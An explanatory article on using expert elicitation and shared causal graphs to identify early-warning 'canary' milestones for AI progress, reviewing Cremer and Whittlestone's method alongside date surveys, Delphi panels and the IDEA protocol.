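# Expert elicitation and shared causal graphs for identifying AI capability milestones

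## Why ask experts for milestones and dependencies as well as dates?

Expert elicitation is a planned way to obtain, record and combine the judgements of people who know a subject. Planners use it when a decision cannot wait for better data. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have mostly used it to ask for dates, such as the year by which machines will translate as well as a person or do every job. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed also asking experts which capabilities have to come first and which of those make others possible. They meant the answers to give regulators and the public early warning. The canaries of the title are advances that warn of further advances, as the birds in coal mines warned of bad air.

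Suppose a restaurant is coming to a quiet street and a neighbour wants a say in its closing hours. The opening is the target event, the event the neighbour needs to know about in advance. Several steps that anyone could check come first: the gas supply works, the kitchen passes inspection, and the council grants a licence. The neighbour could run a small expert elicitation by asking a builder, an inspector and a restaurant owner what these steps are and which depend on which. The neighbour could then draw the result as a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each step or event and an arrow wherever one affects another. The arrows would run from the gas supply to the inspection, from the inspection to the licence, and from the licence to the opening.

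In AI the steps are capability milestones, which are things an AI system can do, stated specifically enough for people to agree whether a system can do them yet. "Wins a hacking competition against human teams" comes close to being specific enough, but "understands computers" is too vague. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that included both winning a hacking competition and the easier task of finding a software vulnerability. One could draw an arrow from finding a vulnerability to winning the competition, and another from winning the competition to a target event such as a wave of automated break-ins.

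### Dates, measures and maps

The respondents to that survey gave only dates. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of the vulnerability by late 2024 and of the competition by the end of 2027. The published table has three dates for each milestone, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent probability, but doesn't show which milestones depend on others. A reader can't tell from the dates whether the competition comes later because it requires the other skill, since the dates would look the same if the two were unrelated.

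A date forecast is a statement such as "50% by 2040". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of these forecasts collected up to that time. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, that year was 2047. Such a date helps with decisions that depend on how much time there is. For example, a ministry that needs five years to train inspectors can use it to judge whether it has that long.

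Progress measures describe what AI systems can do now. The usual measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system solves. A company can use it to check whether a new model has passed the level at which stricter safeguards apply, but it is a poor guide to future capabilities, partly because individual skills do not always change with the average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that general-purpose models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew.

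A dependency map is a set of claims of the form "B becomes more likely once A is done". It helps people decide what to monitor and where to intervene. In one of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples, progress in sentiment analysis (software that detects the feeling in a text) makes social-media bots more engaging, which makes it cheaper to manipulate voters. If these links are right, a regulator worried about elections has a reason to monitor sentiment analysis research, and perhaps to restrict access to it. A predicted arrival date for manipulative bots would not have shown the regulator this connection.

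Planners who have only dates and measures still need to choose a point at which to act, and they can choose badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends concrete triggers for rethinking a plan. It is a report from the American research organisation RAND, first drafted by language models, then checked and revised by human researchers. One trigger is the moment when AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that AI at least "collaborates" in over 90% of its research and development work. "Collaborates" is the fourth of six levels on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It is unclear whether collaboration counts as substantial automation, so the trigger is not yet a good milestone. It is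 also not obvious why the threshold should be one half. To justify that threshold, a map would have to show which later developments become likelier once AI systems pass it.

### The case against relying on date surveys

Cremer and Whittlestone's first objection is that the questions in date surveys are often ambiguous, and the surveys' results support them. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the year with even odds was 2047 for the automation of all tasks but 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. It persists in the latest round, from December 2024, where the years were 2042 and 2098 according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Answers also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In the 2023 round,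 people asked to name a year for a given probability put the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The headline figure of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight.

Their second and third objections are that date surveys define expertise narrowly and give respondents no training in quantitative forecasting. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at six AI conferences and journals, and they concede that these people are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill. Cremer and Whittlestone would add cognitive scientists, developmental psychologists and researchers who study animal minds, who know something about the order in which mental abilities develop. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less and less in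 those venues.

A survey with clearer wording, a wider invitation list and trained respondents would still yield a spread of dates without the reasons for it, and this is the most important problem for what follows. Suppose one expert says 2032 and another says 2070. They may agree about almost everything except whether present methods can learn continually from new data. A single research result could then bring them together, but someone reading only the two dates would not know which result to wait for. The experts themselves may not know that they disagree. Forecasts in the 2023 survey ranged widely, yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they differed from the typical AI researcher on timing, only 10% said "a lot".

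An interviewer can ask experts what would change their minds, so Cremer and Whittlestone's complaint is overstated if it is taken to cover every way of questioning experts. The interviewers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked this, and 22 of the transcripts contain an answer. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning. Another would look for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. These are usable milestones, or nearly so, but the list doesn't show how they are linked. For example, it doesn't show whether the 10,000 error-free lines would bring the tenfold gain closer, or whether either could arrive without the other. Finding out requires asking experts about pairs of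 milestones.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. An arrow in a causal graph is at least the right kind of claim for judging a policy, because it describes how a change in one factor affects another.

Progress measures do not fill the gap. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that several projects track AI carefully, but those projects do not systematically try to rank their indicators by how much each matters for later, more consequential systems. A government with limited staff and dozens of scores to follow needs some ranking. Sarma and colleagues also point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best systems then score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and the people who track the indicators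 must choose which replacements to follow, with no more guidance than before.

### What dates are still good for

Dates are still needed. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda with the same title as the survey paper above, argue that less uncertainty about timing would help governments make better decisions and help safety researchers choose what to work on first. A map without dates may correctly show that A makes B possible, but it is useless as a warning if B follows within two weeks. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their graph has no timescales and leave adding them to future work.

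Dates also let people check whether a forecast was right. In 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated from the rise in chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception in a poor forecasting record, and suspect that it worked because the target was so specific. Some recent forecasts are similarly specific. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of a measure from the nonprofit METR. It is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with 80% success. The best figure at the start was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026, which anyone will be able to check in January,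 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests).

A claimed dependency between milestones is harder to score than a forecast date. Almost any course of events is consistent with "Progress on A will allow further progress on B", unless the people who propose it also state what would count against it. But date forecasts are hard to score too. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, that is, whether events to which a forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Many survey questions also concern feasibility, which Grace and colleagues define as what a well-resourced laboratory could build within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory chooses to, nobody observes when the milestone becomes feasible.

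It makes sense to ask for milestones and dependencies as well as dates, and Cremer and Whittlestone do not really dispute this. They suggest that once experts have identified canaries, forecasters on prediction platforms could estimate dates for them. The map would then show which dates are worth asking for.

### Two meanings of high-level machine intelligence

Much of this literature asks about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but definitions of the term differ. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They exclude tasks for which being human matters in itself, such as jury service. Cremer and Whittlestone define it as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that performs "at the level of an average human adult" on the "key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks".

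Cremer and Whittlestone's definition sets a much lower bar. It requires parity with an average adult, whereas Grace and colleagues require superiority over workers, who are presumably better than average at their own jobs. It also covers only cognitive measures and has no cost requirement. A system that keeps accounts, drafts contracts and plans delivery routes about as well as an ordinary adult, but costs twice the wage and could not rewire a house, might meet it with a few more such skills. The same system would fail Grace and colleagues' definition because it would not outperform workers, would cost more than they do and could not do some physical jobs.

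The 2047 estimate uses a stricter definition of HLMI than the one at the end of Cremer and Whittlestone's graph, so it does not date that endpoint. Readers may confuse the two because Cremer and Whittlestone say they chose HLMI partly because earlier surveys had concentrated on it. Anything that met the stricter definition would almost certainly have met the looser one already, perhaps years before, and a warning sign for the looser event has to come earlier still. Both definitions are hard to check, because the stricter one requires a verdict on every task and the looser one depends on a set of cognitive measures that Cremer and Whittlestone do not list.

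### From roadmaps and surveys to canaries

The method combines much older techniques. Analysts at RAND developed the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) traces scenario planning to RAND as well, in the 1960s. The graphs come from separate work by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who began in the 1970s to draw people's beliefs about a policy question as nodes and arrows. He borrowed the name "cognitive map" from a psychologist's 1948 work on rats. Management researchers such as Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann took up the technique to help groups state what their members knew but had never spelled out, such as why a complex project had failed.

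AI surveys developed separately from all this. The computer scientist Donald Michie reported one in 1973, conducted after a lecture, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. In 2009, thirteen researchers tried to produce something more like a map, a roadmap to human-level AI, but could not agree on one. Each tended to favour the route that suited their own research, and the group ended up with seven test scenarios, from video games to holding down an ordinary job, arranged on a grid of child development stages. Ten years later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged that progress in games and language arguably called more than half of that map into question. They also warned against reading the figure as a measure of how far the field had come. The map had no arrows showing which milestones depended on others, so reaching half of them would not necessarily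 mean the field was halfway to human-level AI.

They judged that nobody had yet mapped the paths to human-level AI as a directed graph, and they proposed to do it with cognitive maps, related scenario techniques and large Delphi panels. They thanked Zoe Cremer, among others, for comments. Gruetzemacher built the idea into a wider forecasting framework in the same year, and Cremer and Whittlestone, who cite that framework with approval, applied the idea to warning signs. They presented their work at a European AI conference workshop in August 2020 and published it in February 2021. The milestones on their HLMI graph came from interviews with 25 experts in several disciplines, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves.

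## How does the canary method get from interviews to warning signs?

Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps. Researchers question experts to collect milestones on the way to a target event. A group of experts then draws a causal graph of how the milestones depend on each other. Finally, the group looks for canaries, the milestones that make much else possible. Cremer and Whittlestone set out a first version in *Canaries in Technology Mines* in 2020 and changed the rule for picking canaries in their longer 2021 paper.

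The method assumes that abilities develop in sequence and that a few of them unlock progress in many other areas. Cremer and Whittlestone give one example from evolution and one from AI. Some researchers think that a musical protolanguage, a songlike form of communication, made grammar possible in early humans. In AI, multi-layered networks and stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that corrects a network's errors in many small steps, arguably enabled the unexpectedly fast progress in translation and in recognising images and speech. The AI example supports the idea that one advance can unlock several, but gradient descent is a training method rather than a capability, so an observer tracking only capabilities would have missed it. Cremer and Whittlestone allow algorithmic innovations to count as canaries, although their demonstration deals almost entirely with abilities and shortcomings.

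### Why the interviewer asks about limits

The interviewer asks experts about what they know from their own work. A machine-learning researcher knows where the methods she uses every day fail, and a psychologist knows which human capacities machines seem to lack. The people running the study then turn the answers into milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking experts directly for the milestones on the way to HLMI, because nobody has built it and so experts have no experience of the route to draw on.

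Mostly this means rewording a complaint as an ability. Suppose an interviewee says that neural networks are poor at building and taking apart sentences by the rules of grammar. The complaint becomes a milestone, "grammar", which is the ability to do this correctly. "Deep learning needs too much data" becomes "efficient learning", the ability to learn from small amounts of data. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.)

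Direct questions can still work when the target event is close to the experts' own jobs. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the interviewers asked AI researchers which milestones they expected to see. Several named the length of task that leading systems can complete, which is measurable. Two named a decision by AI companies to keep their models for internal use to gain an edge in research. That is a sensible warning sign, but it is not a capability, and the researchers would probably not have mentioned it if asked about technical limits. The indirect question keeps experts within their area of knowledge but leaves out warning signs that are not technical.

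### The 25 interviews and the 34 milestones

The HLMI demonstration uses interviews that Cremer conducted in 2019 and early 2020, before the release of the language model GPT-3. By Cremer and Whittlestone's count, nine of the 25 experts worked in machine learning and five in computer science, specialising in AI. Three were philosophers of mind and AI, two were cognitive psychologists and two were mathematicians. One expert each came from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The experts came from universities and companies and were at different career stages. The mix is much broader than in the date surveys, although more than half the group came from machine learning or computer science.

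The interviews were semi-structured: Cremer had a set of core questions but let the conversation follow each person's expertise. Philosophers did not have to answer questions about adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a network), or machine-learning experts questions about child development. She asked what deep learning would never be able to do, and whether the interviewee saw limits that others seemed not to notice. Everyone received the same definition of HLMI, the one based on the average adult. No cognitive tests for it existed, so the interviewees were free to decide which abilities counted. Their answers range from narrow engineering problems to consciousness.

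Cremer originally wanted to find out why experts disagree about deep learning, not to make predictions. She warned that the interviews dealt with deep learning as it then was, so people should be careful about using them to estimate progress more than a few years ahead. Mapping the route to HLMI, which many experts then placed decades away, comes close to that use.

Cremer and Whittlestone reworded the limits as 34 milestones and published them in a table with a one-sentence definition of each. Some examples:

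- Object permanence: representing an object as still existing when it is out of sight.
- Causal reasoning: detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them.
- Reading comprehension: following the narrative, themes and relations between characters in a long text.
- Common sense: having background beliefs that are useful across many tasks.
- Metric identification: finding a measure of success for a complex task, such that a system which optimises the measure does the task as intended.
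- Conscious perception: experiencing the world from a first-person perspective.

Few of these are specific enough for people to agree on whether a system has reached them, and none of the definitions includes a pass mark. If a system summarised a novel but confused two of the characters, one researcher could call it reading comprehension and another could disagree. There is no agreed test for conscious perception. The table also includes interpretability, which is the ability of humans to understand what goes on inside a network, not a capability of an AI system.

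Cremer and Whittlestone kept each interviewee's own terms and acknowledge that several entries may describe the same problem. For example, cross-domain generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned in one task to another, sounds a lot like analogical reasoning. They recommend following the interviews with a survey of a much larger group to check which milestones are widely accepted, but the demonstration doesn't include one.

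That check would have mattered, because the interviewees disagreed about what HLMI needs. The pessimists took problems with grammar, or with forming clean abstract representations, as signs that essential insights were missing. The optimists thought either that deep learning would overcome these problems or that intelligence did not require these abilities. A table of every limit anyone named hides this dispute, because an ability that one person considered important gets the same kind of entry as one that twenty considered indispensable.

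### Who drew the arrows

In the 2020 version of the second step, the organisers invite experts to a workshop and train them briefly in drawing causal graphs. The experts then split into small groups, each with as wide a mix of disciplines as possible, and each group draws a graph. To merge them, the organisers start with what the graphs have in common. A mediator leads a discussion of the remaining disagreements, and the experts vote on whatever they cannot settle. In the looser 2021 version, each expert may draw a graph alone before the discussion, or the whole group may draw one together from the start. Either way, the main question about any pair of milestones is whether they are related at all.

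None of this happened in the demonstration. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the graph records their hypotheses about the problems the 25 experts raised. Neither paper reports that any of those experts reviewed the result. Cremer and Whittlestone write that the graph has "limited validity" and is one of many possible mappings, and they cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible.

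Cremer and Whittlestone drew the causal graph as a fuzzy cognitive map in VenSim, a program for modelling systems of causes and effects. In such a map, each node can take a value between 0 and 1 for how far what it represents is present, and each arrow can have a weight for the strength of the influence. They left out the weights and used only positive arrows, so an arrow from A to B means only that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. In their example, the ability to form abstract concepts helps a system account for things it cannot observe, which in turn helps it reason about causes.

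Leaving out the weights was reasonable, since the milestones are so abstract that any number would have been a guess. But without weights, a condition that is nearly essential to a milestone looks the same on the map as one that helps slightly. Because the map uses only positive arrows, it also can't show one advance making another less important. For example, if systems learned to get all the experience they need from simulations, the ability to learn from a handful of real examples might matter much less.

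The map is also less tidy than the table. In the 2021 version, Cremer and Whittlestone merged three of the table's entries (representation, variable binding and disentanglement) into one node, and left out conscious perception and interpretability. Some nodes are still worded as limits, such as "adversarial attacks" and "catastrophic forgetting", which is the tendency of a network to lose old skills when it learns new ones. Taken literally, a positive arrow into "catastrophic forgetting" would mean that progress elsewhere makes networks forget more. Readers have to add the word "overcoming" themselves, and in a workshop with a dozen people from different disciplines, some might not.

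### Flexible memory, arrow by arrow

Cremer and Whittlestone explain in detail the arrows around one node, flexible memory. This is the ability to recognise and store reusable information in a form that a system can retrieve, and can update when it learns something new. One arrow leads into the node and five lead out. To see the reasons for these arrows, suppose that a robot looks after a family's house.

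The arrow into flexible memory comes from the merged node for representation. Raw observations contain too much detail to store, so a system needs compressed, abstract representations before it can have a useful memory. The robot cannot keep every camera image of the kitchen, so it has to be able to record something like "the spare key is in the blue jar".

One of the outgoing arrows leads to reinterpretation, the ability to revise one's understanding of old data without retraining from scratch. In March the robot mistook a stranger in the hall for a burglar, and in April it learns that he is the new lodger. It can correct the mistake only if it can find the March memory and change it.

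Two more arrows lead to learning from dynamic data and to continual learning, both for the same reason. A system that keeps learning while its data change must be able to store earlier data, retrieve them correctly and modify them as new data arrive. When the children's timetable changes in September, the robot has to replace the old times and keep everything else it knows about the school run.

The fourth outgoing arrow leads to what the table calls navigating brittle environments, which are complex settings with unclear rewards and long waits for feedback. If the robot prunes the roses in February, it doesn't see until June whether it pruned them correctly. It then has to remember where it cut and update its best guess about how to prune. The last arrow leads to analogical reasoning. To see that the filter in the new dryer works like the one in the old dishwasher, the robot has to retrieve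 a representation of the dishwasher and compare it with the dryer.

Each of these reasons is plausible, but it is less clear that the five arrows lead to five separate abilities. The table defines continual learning as learning "continuously as new data is acquired" and learning from dynamic data as learning "from a continually changing stream of data". Someone who considered these the same ability would merge the nodes, and flexible memory would have four outgoing arrows instead of five. Merging can also raise a count, as with the node for representation, which has all the arrows that its three parts would otherwise have divided or shared. A node's out-degree (the number of arrows that leave it) thus depends partly on how finely the people drawing the map happened to divide the abilities, and in 2020 out-degree determined which nodes were canaries.

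### From two canaries to three

Under the 2020 rule, the experts look for nodes with significantly more outgoing arrows than the rest, and decide for themselves what counts as significant. Two nodes qualified, flexible memory and "symbol-like representations". The second is the ability to build abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and reuse. A system with this ability could store "red" and "ball" separately and so recognise a blue ball the first time it saw one. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that this ability underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

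An arrow runs from one canary to the other, so if the map is right, a regulator who saw progress on representations should expect progress on memory to follow. Seeing both would not give the regulator two independent signs that HLMI was closer.

In 2021 there were three canaries. Flexible memory stayed, but its description was corrected. The 2020 text said it unlocked the ability to learn how to learn, but none of the five arrows explained there leads to that ability. The 2021 text lists reinterpretation instead, which does have an arrow. Symbol-like representations became "representations that allow variable-binding and disentanglement", where variable binding means attaching a symbol to something learned, much as algebra uses x. The new canary was "positing unobservables", the ability to use concepts that are not visible features of a scene, such as how many objects there are or what a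 person intends.

Cremer and Whittlestone's 2021 version also changed the rule for identifying canaries. A canary can be either a node with many outgoing arrows or a bottleneck, meaning a single node that restricts access to a later milestone of great significance. In the restaurant example, connecting the electricity makes many things possible, including the ovens, the lights and the card reader. The licence makes only one thing possible, but the restaurant cannot open without it. The second criterion was a real improvement because counting arrows alone would pick the electricity and miss the licence, which a neighbour worried about closing hours should watch.

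It is unclear whether the new criterion affected the HLMI map. Cremer and Whittlestone do not say whether positing unobservables qualified as a bottleneck or by its number of arrows, and the map's caption still lists only "most outgoing arrows". Positing unobservables may have qualified as a bottleneck, since they describe it as important for causal reasoning.

Bottlenecks are also hard to identify on the HLMI map because an arrow means only that one kind of progress makes another more likely, whereas a bottleneck is something the later milestone cannot do without. Even if the only arrow into causal reasoning came from positing unobservables, the arrows' stated meaning would allow a system to learn to reason about causes in some other way. The reasons given for the flexible-memory arrows use stronger words, such as "prerequisite" and "must", so Cremer and Whittlestone may have meant some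 arrows as necessary conditions. They note in 2021 that experts can specify an arrow this way. Experts looking for bottlenecks would have to do so for each arrow, and even then neither paper gives a formal test for what qualifies as a canary.

### The voter-manipulation example

Before the HLMI map, the 2021 paper gives another example, about a social harm. The target event is the use of language models and related software to manipulate elections more cheaply or more effectively. Cremer and Whittlestone describe what researchers would do, but they did not interview anyone or draw a graph for this example, so it has no results.

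The researchers would begin by interviewing people who know what currently limits manipulation, such as managers of online political campaigns, foreign consulting firms that specialise in social media, or government bodies that run fake accounts. The interviewees would list the technical obstacles they run into. One might be that social bots, automated accounts that pose as people, do not converse well enough. Targeted users often leave a chat once they realise they are talking to a bot, which gives the bot little time to influence them.

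Cremer and Whittlestone then assume, for illustration, that language processing is the main obstacle. The researchers would bring in a different set of experts for a workshop. Machine-learning specialists would explain what stands in the way of more convincing bots, while developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would share what they know about the order in which linguistic skills develop. The whole group would draw one graph. A mediator would ask for the reasoning behind each connection and keep people from making judgements outside their field. If the group could not agree, it would take a majority vote. It would then mark the milestones that have many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that later milestones could not bypass. Sentiment analysis, the regulator's example from earlier, is a placeholder for whatever the group might find.

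The two-stage questioning is a good idea, though the HLMI demonstration did not need it. People who know what limits a harm often do not know how the technology will develop, so the plan asks each group about its own subject, on the same principle as asking researchers about limits. The plan's weak point is the first set of interviews. A firm that runs fake accounts has little reason to tell researchers which obstacles it most wants removed, particularly if the answers are meant to help regulators keep those obstacles in place. Former employees or investigators might be more forthcoming, but their knowledge would be less current.

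Narrower questions like this one probably suit the method better than HLMI does. Cremer and Whittlestone expect experts to be more certain about well-defined, near-term applications. People can also measure how long users stay in a chat, for instance, but nobody can yet measure "concept formation" in a way a whole workshop would accept.

### Has anyone run the whole method?

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a full trial, in which experts draw the graph, merge their versions and pick the canaries. Later publications have mostly repeated the original demonstration. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, reprints the HLMI map and reports that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" that internal representations, memory and the ability to account for unobservable phenomena may be crucial enablers. "Found" is too strong,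 because the two researchers proposed the map's arrows as hypotheses. The review recommends that AI companies use causal mapping to explore how dangerous capabilities depend on one another, and assumes that they already do something similar on whiteboards.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists causal mapping among the measures for managing risks from general-purpose AI. It uses "concept formation" and "flexible memory" as sample nodes and suggests that nodes with more outgoing arrows may be especially crucial. The 2020 rule is the same, except that it also includes bottlenecks. A reader of both documents might think three separate sources confirm the same two or three abilities, when all of them go back to one map.

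The 2021 paper reappeared in September 2024 in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, where Cremer and Whittlestone still call on future work to test the method in practice. A reprint might omit newer studies, so this is weak evidence that there were none. The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues also leaves it to future work to match milestones to capability thresholds.

The effort involved may be one reason. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that drawing such a graph and finding its canaries may sometimes be as complicated as a full scientific research project. Cremer's interviews took 30 to 60 minutes each, but 34 milestones allow 1,122 possible arrows, counting both directions for every pair. At one minute per arrow, a group would need almost 19 hours to consider them all.

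## How should experts be chosen, questioned and combined?

Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a mixed panel, a mediator, and a vote on arrows the experts cannot agree on. Other fields have more detailed procedures, mostly for obtaining numbers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Such procedures could supply dates for milestones or probabilities for arrows, but they work best when the experts have experience with something similar to what they are asked about.

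### Who is an expert on a capability that does not exist?

Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, give two conditions for good judgements of uncertainty. The task should be learnable, so that people get better at it by doing it, and it should resemble the expert's usual work. A weather forecaster predicting rain meets both conditions, because she makes the same kind of forecast every day and soon sees whether it rained. Nobody forecasting HLMI meets them. Some parts of the question come closer, but different people have the relevant experience for each part.

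Machine-learning researchers have learned from many training runs which methods tend to keep working on slightly harder problems, and they may also know of unpublished results. But they have had no such feedback on which abilities HLMI needs. Cognitive scientists can draw on the order in which children develop abilities, but machines need not follow it. Children talk before they play chess, whereas a program beat the best human chess player decades before any program could hold an ordinary conversation.

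Domain specialists, such as the campaign managers in the voter-manipulation example, know what currently limits a harm, while trained forecasters know how to turn mixed evidence into a probability. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes a five-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The winning team picked its superforecasters from more than 3,000 people by their results, in effect giving the other 98% no weight. The questions were about current events, so a good record on them is only partial evidence of skill at forecasting new technology.

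Each group should therefore get the questions it knows most about, and questions about dates should go mainly to the forecasters. A panel also needs several people from each group. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI, so one machine-learning researcher cannot represent the others. They also suggest including econometricians and historians of technology, who might question assumptions that AI researchers share.

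Employees of the leading AI companies have seen the newest systems, but they also gain or lose from what the public and regulators believe about those systems. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A panel could still question employees about present systems and get its probability estimates from other people.

### Interviews and the wording of questions

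An interviewer can ask an expert to explain an answer, and can notice when two experts use the same word differently. Cooke and colleagues consider one-to-one interviews better for exploring an expert's reasoning. Meetings in which experts discuss the questions and then answer individually are faster, but each expert is less involved. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. The large surveys that ask experts when AI will reach certain milestones work in much this way, so by this standard they survey opinion rather than measure uncertainty.

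Cooke and colleagues also recommend framing each question as a thought experiment about a measurement that someone could make in principle. Instead of "Will AI be good at hacking by 2028?", experts could be asked "If an independent tester gives the best AI system on sale in January 2028 twenty unpublished software flaws, and a day for each, how many will it exploit?" Differences between their answers would then reflect different views about AI rather than different interpretations of "good".

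Even a good interviewer cannot obtain everything an expert knows. Bolger and Wright cite psychological research suggesting that experts often have no access to the processes behind their own judgements, perhaps because their skill comes from many remembered cases. An engineer may correctly sense that a method will fail but give the wrong reason. This matters more when eliciting a causal graph than a date, because the graph records the reasons. Bolger and Wright add that experts can probably put some of their knowledge into words, but that researchers do not yet know when eliciting it improves judgement.

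### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study the experts are anonymous to each other and never have to meet. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe the usual steps:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone.
2. The facilitator sends back a summary, which may be just the average answer or may include the experts' reasons and confidence.
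3. The experts answer again, and may change their minds.
4. The rounds continue until the answers hardly change. The facilitator then combines the final answers, usually with equal weights.

Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance, then learns that the panel's median is 40% and that another panellist has seen a promising unpublished result. He may raise his estimate to 30%. If he knows why the result will not last, he can keep his estimate at 10% and explain why, and the others will read his explanation in the next round.

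Delphi keeps panellists anonymous to prevent common problems with meetings. Members of a group may follow the most dominant or dogmatic person, care more about harmony than accuracy, or talk mainly about what everybody already knows. Some contribute little because they expect others to do the work. Delphi does less to reduce errors that the whole panel shares. If most panellists are too optimistic about AI, their average will be too optimistic. Bolger and colleagues point out that the apparent agreement may also make people more confident in that average.

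Bolger and Wright argue that Delphi panellists improve their answers mainly when they see each other's reasons, since they learn from an average alone only how far they are from everyone else. In a forecasting experiment, Bolger and colleagues varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions. People were least likely to change their answers in medium-sized groups and more likely to in smaller or larger ones, but group size had no effect on how much the answers improved. An organiser should therefore not treat frequent revisions in the second round as a sign that the method is working.

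Researchers also disagree about whether larger panels are more reliable. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), which used language models in place of human experts, gives 15 to 20 people as the usual size of a human panel, but some panels have had hundreds or thousands of members.

### Delphi studies on AI in practice

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The experts used five-point scales to rate who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for dealing with them, and could answer "Don't know". Before the second and third rounds, they received charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons for them, both in full and in summary. Sharing the reasons follows Bolger and Wright's advice, and the "Don't know" option means that a lawyer doesn't have to guess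 about something only an engineer would know.

The organisers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of responses were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. This is a strict test of agreement, but it cannot show whether the three rounds made the experts more accurate, because no one can later check a group's true vulnerability on a five-point scale.

A policy Delphi looks for disagreements among experts as well as agreements. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to find the main tensions in European AI governance. This method may suit causal graphs better than one that aims for consensus. If half of a panel thinks that memory is necessary for continual learning and half does not, the organisers should record the dispute and find out what evidence would settle it. Sarma and colleagues also want organisers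 to establish whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, since new evidence is most likely to help with disagreements about facts.

Drop-out is a common problem. *Explainable AI* (2024), a Delphi study on how medical AI should explain its advice, invited 135 people, and 39 took part. Seven answered only in the first round and 14 only in the second, so only 18 could revise an earlier answer after seeing the group's. Any change in the average between rounds could have come from the change of panellists. The review *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* advises having at least ten people from each type of expert and, in some fields, inviting five to ten times as many as the study needs. For a canary panel with four types of expert, that means at least 40 participants and perhaps 200 to 400 invitations.

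### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first study a question alone and give a private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates and reasons and discuss them with a facilitator, who brings out differences in evidence and in how people understand the question. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. The experts do not have to agree, so they can discuss the question frankly.

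Under the protocol, experts estimating a quantity first give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The best guess comes third so that experts think about both extremes before they settle on a number. For the probability of a single event, the first three answers are enough.

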